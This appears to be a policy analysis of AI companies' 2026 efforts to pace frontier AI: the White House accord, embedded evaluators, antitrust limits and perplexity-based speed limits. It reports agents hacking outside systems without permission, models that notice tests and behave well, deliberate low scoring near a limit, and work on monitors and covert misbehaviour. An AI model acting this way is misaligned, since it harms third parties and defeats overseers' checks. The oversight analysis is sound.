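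OpenAI also delayed some of its work. On 7 August it suspended any work on Astra, its next generation of models, that did not yet meet new security requirements. On 18 August it said it had paused model testing for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, as Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reported. In late September, after more incidents came to light, it stopped training again and said it expected to have to "hit pause" in future, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

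These pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, but they are only weak evidence that it would slow down to get its rivals to do the same. A company that discovers its testing systems are insecure has reason to stop and repair them whatever its rivals do, and the first pause in training Astra lasted only a little over two weeks.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They cited competitive pressure and wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet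 ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day it appeared, shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI employees, 191 from Google employees and 62 from Meta employees. A day later, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI operation. Thezvi considered Musk's company the only conspicuous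 absence. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, but OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Some signatories saw the letter mainly as a way to show people what others thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every laboratory, in China as well as the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

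Others signed with much less conviction. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one during a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was advancing dangerously fast yet. David Clyde of OpenAI, by contrast, was "quite afraid" of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

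All of them could sign the letter because its request was modest. Thezvi admired that restraint and thought a stronger text would have lost signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that readers could take the letter to be about ordinary security problems when many signatories feared something far worse.

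That compromise limits what a rival could learn from the signatures. They showed that many senior people at competing companies wanted the option of slowing down together, but even a company at L = 300 would want that. Sawyer's and Hadfield's comments show that some signatories were not yet ready to use it. The letter probably did more for Kingdon's policy stream, because it was an effort to prepare a solution before anyone had to use it. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, similarly argued in her comment that a system for pacing AI would be very hard to design and that nobody could safely invent one during a crisis.

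### Amodei's essay and the replies

Pressure grew in early September. On 4 September the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI laws urged the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). A few days later Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

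In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which had done little damage. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. He also answered his own question from 2023 about what to do with extra time, saying that researchers could now learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong.

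He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him but favoured different remedies. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks and that the company would also admit embedded evaluators. Amodei had argued that companies needed government help with competition law before they could coordinate fully. The next day Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had proposed that competitors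 review each other's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his July proposal for an industry standards body that would test frontier models (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

This went further than the extinction statement of 2023 because four company heads had now publicly endorsed a particular action, slowing the improvement of their models. None said by how much or for how long. That weekend, only Altman matched Amodei's commitment to admit evaluators, which does not itself slow development.

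Kingdon's conditions for policy change were now partly met. The companies' leaders recognised the problem, and the available solutions included embedded evaluators, peer review and a standards body. Political support was mixed. State lawmakers were pushing for action, but Washington and Beijing were both unenthusiastic about a slowdown. This mixed support may help explain why the agreements that followed within weeks were voluntary.

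### Alarm, share sales or shutting out competitors

Many people doubted that fear was the reason for the warnings. One alternative explanation is money. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and OpenAI had also filed for a listing. A chief executive who warns that AI may soon be able to take over the internet is also telling investors how powerful his products are. Trent called the timing "not subtle" and described existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department.

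The other suspicion, reflected in Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, is that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out. Alberto, a technology blogger who chose to take Amodei's worries at face value, pointed out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else, so they could slow down without losing their position. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. In July Anthropic had also not signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Amodei instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's outputs, and denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban open-weight models.

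The share-sale explanation fits some of the evidence poorly. Google has been a public company since 2004, yet Hassabis backed the essay and nearly 200 Google employees signed the July letter. One of them, O'Callahan, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere, and suggested that people look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is disturbing. His testimony is good evidence of engineers' motives but less informative about why their employers endorsed the letter. OpenAI also suspended a training run, which would be an odd way to impress investors. The company's disclosure of the breach is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police.

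A wish to keep competitors behind is harder to rule out. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is ahead is willing to pause at a much lower level of fear than one that is behind. A frightened leader and a leader who only wants to stay ahead might therefore both call for a slowdown. Only the frightened one would accept a limit that let others catch up, and Amodei has said he would not accept one that let China do so.

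The order of events suggests that real alarm was the main reason the rivals joined in. Quartz had read Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as partly a "positioning statement", and Anthropic already had commercial reasons to want rules on its competitors. Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not back him until after the summer's incidents. But the share sales and the midterm elections were also closer by September, so the incidents alone can't explain the rivals' support. The listings will partly test this. If a company's support for pacing fades after it sells its shares, even though incidents continue, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

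## What the companies agreed to in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch with President Trump, who also signed. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's models. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. That autumn Anthropic and OpenAI also gave outside evaluators access, and Anthropic delayed some of its own work. Amodei had asked for a limit on how fast the companies as a group can improve their models, and neither the accord nor these other steps set one.

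### The four layers

The text of the accord fills about a page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
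- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The line about hacking plainly comes from the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine noted that by the time of the signing, Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission.

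The accord is less clear about how firmly the companies committed themselves. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) pointed out that it only suggests companies "should" adopt the four layers. But the signers ended by writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. This most naturally reads as a promise by the six companies and a recommendation that others do the same, though a signer that wanted to back out could still cite the word "should".

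The accord is not legally binding and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It also names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and according to the text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

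In September the accord had no deadlines either. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House announced some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committees is the least firm, as the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January to review compliance.

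These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will be much harder to tell whether the minimum standards are any good. The White House did not publish the standards' content with the dates, and a company could meet the deadline by writing down what it already does.

### What Seoul had that the accord lacks

All the signers except Nvidia were among the first sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nvidia joined those commitments later. The older text is much stronger on one point.

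| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signers | 16 companies from several countries | Six US companies |
| Danger thresholds | Each company defines the risks it would consider intolerable | None |
| If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Do not develop or deploy the model | Fix the problem, with no duty to stop |
| Outside assessment | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do | Use an independent auditor or evaluator |
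| Oversight inside the company | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Penalties | None | None |

In 2024 the companies promised to stop, though few of their leaders thought the danger was close. They left that promise out in 2026, even though several of their leaders were by then saying the danger was close. This counts against the idea that alarm produces deeper commitments.

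The Seoul promise was less demanding than it sounds, since each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Companies also gave up nothing by making it at the time, because no model was near the level of danger at which they had promised to stop. By 2026, a company signing the same sentence might have had to act on it within a year or so. Anthropic had already dropped its own version in February. If this explanation is right, alarm gives companies more reason to want a promise to stop, but also makes them take more seriously what they would give up by keeping it.

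The list of signers also matters because a joint text can only go as far as its least willing party will accept. This one needed the signature of a president who had said days earlier that the United States would not be putting on brakes. It also needed the signature of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a halt in training would leave idle. Amodei might well have signed something stronger with Altman and Hassabis alone. The company heads may have reached shared urgency while the full group of signers had not.

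A more generous explanation is that nobody needed to repeat the promise. The accord does not cancel the Seoul commitments, so they formally still apply to all six signers. This explanation is less convincing because the companies did not mention Seoul when they explained what they would do about the summer's incidents, and Anthropic had just given up a similar promise of its own.

The accord goes further than Seoul on inspection. A Seoul signatory could comply by explaining that it let no outsiders in, whereas the accord calls for an outside auditor at every company. Amodei proposed roughly this order, with checking first and limits later, and it makes sense if the companies are in an assurance game. But the accord's auditors examine each company's controls and report to that company's board. Unless the results also reach other companies, Google learns nothing from an audit of Meta that would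 make it more willing to slow down.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could close some of that gap because they can publish. Anthropic announced its terms for them on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

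Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to a redaction in public as long as it does not reveal what was removed. These terms were apparently hard to secure. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. But a trade secret about how a company trains its models can also be the evidence an evaluator needs to judge whether those models are dangerous.

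Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access than METR. The company plans three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access once that review is finished.

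It is too early to say what the new access has added. METR's publications list includes reviews of two sections of the August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. But METR had already reviewed the equivalent section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report, in May, before anyone from METR was embedded. Better evidence that the access helped would be a finding that Anthropic had not already made, about something METR could only have seen from inside.

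### Four organisations at OpenAI

Altman had promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out in detail:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether they have tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice.
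- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can choose its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing what it should cover.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
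- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal.

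Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, so an employee can't use this route to report a problem quietly.

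OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Some of the harshest critics were recent OpenAI employees. Mikita Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company, he heard outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already committed publicly. According to thezvi, Balesni is one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly over how they shared information with an outside safety project. The three have a grievance, but they also know better than most people what an evaluator would need to see.

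None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, an objection raised by thezvi. This is the most important objection for a shared commitment. Apollo may find out a good deal about whether the models are trustworthy, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down also wants to know whether OpenAI is keeping its word, and nobody at OpenAI is assigned to check that.

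Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case, though its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. It also shows how limited earlier outside scrutiny was. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in were on site for six days in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Four months is a great improvement, but an evaluator with full access and a small staff would still miss a lot when hundreds of agents are producing records around the clock.

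Anthropic's arrangement with METR is close to what it promised in September, but OpenAI's arrangements are not close to its own September pledge. OpenAI may still catch up. It and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If that goes ahead with broader access, OpenAI's arrangements in November will look like a slow start, but if the pilots end, it will be fair to say that Altman's promise failed within a few months.

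### What Anthropic did alone

Of the companies' autumn commitments, two by Anthropic come closest to actual pacing. Anthropic committed to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and to wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on its successors. Neither commitment depended on another company matching it first.

The 14-day wait is aimed at the speed-up that worried Amodei in September. Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the company gives up the new model's advantage over the old one. That advantage may be small if the new model is only a slightly better research assistant. It will grow if each generation contributes much more than the last, and in that case the wait would do the most good, but Anthropic would also be most tempted to break its promise.

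The six-week delay is harder to assess because only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have started, and large training runs are delayed for many reasons. A rival would want to know whether the computing power sat idle or went to other research. METR's staff might be able to find out, and even a brief statement from them would be better evidence than another from Anthropic.

Both steps fall well short of what Amodei wants from everyone. He has proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, at least four times as long as the wait his own company accepted. Anthropic's behaviour looks like that of a company at L = 800 in the two-company game, which would give up a little alone and much more if the other company did too, so the gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Its behaviour is still better evidence of alarm than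 a signature on the accord, because a company at L = 300 would have no reason to make the same sacrifice unless it valued the publicity.

### How much the accord changed

The best argument that the accord is a real first step is that the government endorsed outside auditors. Eastland saw this as a real shift because Trump had dismissed fears of catastrophe as a hoax, and his former AI adviser David Sacks, who was at the lunch, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Officials distrusted the evaluators partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. The December dates also count in the accord's favour, since a document meant only for publicity would not have needed a follow-up meeting.

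For Anthropic and OpenAI, though, the accord mostly restates existing practice. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* concluded that the accord's commitments did not go much further than those the frontier companies had already made. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators before the lunch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI now presents its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI does not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The accord may even have done some harm here by giving OpenAI a lower standard to measure itself against.

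The other four signers, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, have more room to change. METR's list for 2026 contains several reviews and tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems but none of theirs. They may use other evaluators, so the list alone proves little. But if Meta and SpaceXAI hire credible auditors by the end of December and let them publish, the accord will have led to public audits, which September's declarations of support did not.

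It will sometimes be hard to tell whether the accord caused a company's safety measures. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already have internal safety teams, Illinois has legislated for safety audits, and California has just created a process for validating AI auditors. A company that hires an auditor in December, for example, may be preparing for state law rather than acting on the accord.

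The four layers may matter less than the line about regular meetings. The Center for AI Safety suggested that if the line in effect gives companies the competition-law waiver Amodei wanted, it could be the most important part of the accord. Crowell & Moring thought the meetings might instead raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the alleged coordination. The law firm's caution seems right to the extent that a president's signature on a voluntary text doesn't bind a court. Even so, regular meetings with the government's approval will make it easier for companies to discuss a limit.

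Large companies may also gain from the accord. A start-up would find it much harder than Google to pay for a board committee and an outside auditor, and the six signers will draft standards that smaller firms may later have to meet. The accord currently places no burden on companies that did not sign, so large companies would gain this advantage only if Congress or the states made those standards law. Hindustan Times listed Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su and Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended without signing. If they had the chance to sign, they evidently saw little benefit in joining.

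### What can be judged by December

The accord passes the text test so far. The December dates added detail and removed nothing, but two months is a short time. Judged by its wording, the accord is deeper than the Seoul commitments on inspection but shallower on restraint.

There has been little time so far to see whether the companies will do what they agreed to. The first deadline is 31 December, and knowing who each company's auditor is will be more informative than knowing that it has one. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into the spring of 2027, so its two reports will probably come after the companies have declared their minimum standards. Until evaluators publish, outsiders know the terms of access but very little about what the evaluators have found.

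Nobody can yet apply the disadvantage test. It would need a situation like one where an auditor tells a board committee that the controls on a new model do not work, when the launch is a week away and a rival has just released something better. Under the accord, the committee should see that the company fixes the problem, but the accord does not require the company to hold back the model in the meantime.

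## What keeps companies from agreeing on a limit

Even if every frontier developer wanted to limit how fast AI improves, and knew the others did too, they would have to agree on a limit without breaking competition law. They would also need something to measure and a way to tell whether a rival had exceeded the limit.

### When a promise to slow down is illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies compete on quality as well as price, so a deal to improve products more slowly can be illegal for the same reason as a deal to raise prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls. The carmakers settled and accepted a ban on such agreements.

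A good motive may not help AI companies much if they argue that, unlike the carmakers, who held back a remedy, they would be holding back a danger. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court held that rivals cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful, and that people who believe this should take it up with Congress. Amodei's case for pacing is largely that competition makes AI more dangerous. Courts are more tolerant of joint technical standards, whose benefits they weigh against the harm to competition. A rule that no model may pass a certain score until its developer can monitor it would therefore probably do better in court than a bare promise to slow down.

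On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They argue that the companies made a deal to slow down, largely in public through the statements of 12 September, and that the deal harms consumers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an exemption (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*).

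These are allegations, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that there was an agreement. Public posts might be enough in principle. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each gone along with terms proposed in the same letter, knowing that the others had received it. But the September posts contained no terms, and Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so subscribers may struggle to show what they lost. The vagueness that made the endorsements weak as commitments is also their best legal defence. A limit with a number and a date would lack that defence, and successful plaintiffs in such cases can collect three times their losses.

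The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies, but the inquiry it has confirmed concerns possible risks to consumers rather than competition. AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the inquiry came after companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside websites. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

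If anything, this inquiry gives companies a reason to be careful, because a developer that expects to be held liable for its agents' behaviour has more to lose from an accident. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is less encouraging about joint rules. *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026), in the Russian newspaper MK, reports his warning that big companies should not push for standards that only they can meet. It also reports that the inquiry extends to METR.

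Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but its assurance doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. An act of Congress could bind them, but an exemption for conversations might still not cover the agreement on a limit that the conversations were meant to produce.

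Without an antitrust exemption, companies can lobby together for a law, warn one another about attacks and dangerous behaviour if they leave out prices and release plans, and help a standards body write safety standards. Members who used the body to hold back a competitor would still risk breaking antitrust law. Each company can also publish its own measurements, and by 4 December OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had each published training figures that developers normally keep private.

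Securities law can also be an obstacle. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi expected Anthropic to delay publishing until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends, because shareholders could challenge any number it released. Anthropic published before that date.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Those figures came out because OpenAI wanted the industry to adopt them as a common measure. On 22 November the company's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

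A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in a four-token test text. Their product is 0.01, and the fourth root of that, about 0.32, is the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or about 3.2, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among about three equally likely tokens. A better model that assigned 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 would have a perplexity of about 2.2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

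OpenAI measures its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. It tests them on a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from about 37% to 47%.

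Pachocki argues for a limit on loss mainly because nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit could stop developers before they reach abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed loss until their ability to monitor AI reached some milestone. He gave the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out.

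On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. They suggested perplexity "alongside other evaluations" as the measure, and they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. Neither they nor Pachocki named a first limit or a date. Pachocki's essay also did not specify who would check that a developer had reached the milestone, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) pointed out. Altman called the proposal a high-level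 idea whose details would matter a lot.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives these figures:

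| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The problem extends beyond these four models. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress then came from later stages of training. A loss limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it is a better guide now, but it could become a poor one again.

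Kaplan also warned that a loss limit would be easy to game. To cheat on a test, a company normally has to make its model look better, which takes some work, but under a loss limit it would want the model to look worse at predicting text. For example, it could leave most computer code out of pretraining so that the model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach it to program afterwards.

His third worry is that companies that could not go further in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn them in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's automated tests found somewhat less misaligned behaviour in its models with more pretraining, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If pretraining is the safer way to make a model more capable, a limit on it alone could make AI more dangerous.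 Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at noticing when someone is testing them, so the lower scores may partly reflect models behaving well because they know they are being tested.

The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. In a list quoted by Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses progress made outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Kaplan accepted one of Pachocki's main concerns, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. Both want several measures, but they disagree about how much a limit should depend on loss. Kaplan is right that a limit could not be based on loss alone.

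The comparison problem looks easier to solve. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token and the one that divides it into 80 tokens has a loss of 1.00. Microsoft avoided this problem when it reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its models, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies could instead report loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they divide it. They would still need a test text that none of them had trained on, and the shared one now belongs to OpenAI.

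### Limits on computing power or test scores

Another option is to limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. A common rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers can make this estimate before training starts, so they can't cross a compute limit by surprise.

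California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. A pacing limit at that level would have had little effect in 2026. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心. The models below that level included some that advanced the frontier.

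A lower compute limit would constrain developers at first, but they keep learning to do more with the same compute. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years a fixed limit would allow models that had once needed nine times as much compute. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus prefers limiting perplexity to limiting compute because perplexity also falls when a company trains more efficiently. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws largely assumed better AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering. A limit on pretraining loss would also miss gains from longer reasoning.

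Tests of a finished model's abilities capture progress that OpenAI's loss curve barely reflects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies adopted reasoning models and put more into reinforcement learning.

A test can show that a model is over the limit only after the model exists, when someone could already steal it or use it to build the next one. Tests also become less useful over time. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observed that developers know much more about raising scores than about designing meaningful tests for the best models. A company close to a limit would also benefit if its model deliberately scored low.

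A workable limit would probably use compute or loss as an early warning and test scores to decide whether a model exceeds it. Kaplan's own list fits this approach. It includes capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded evaluators, and a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. A long list is difficult because rivals have to agree on every item, and each will favour the measures that leave its own models room to improve.

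### Checking what a rival is doing

OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It can learn some things about other labs from outside. Satellite images show the size of a data centre and how much cooling equipment it has, and records of power connections and chip sales give a rough idea of its capacity.

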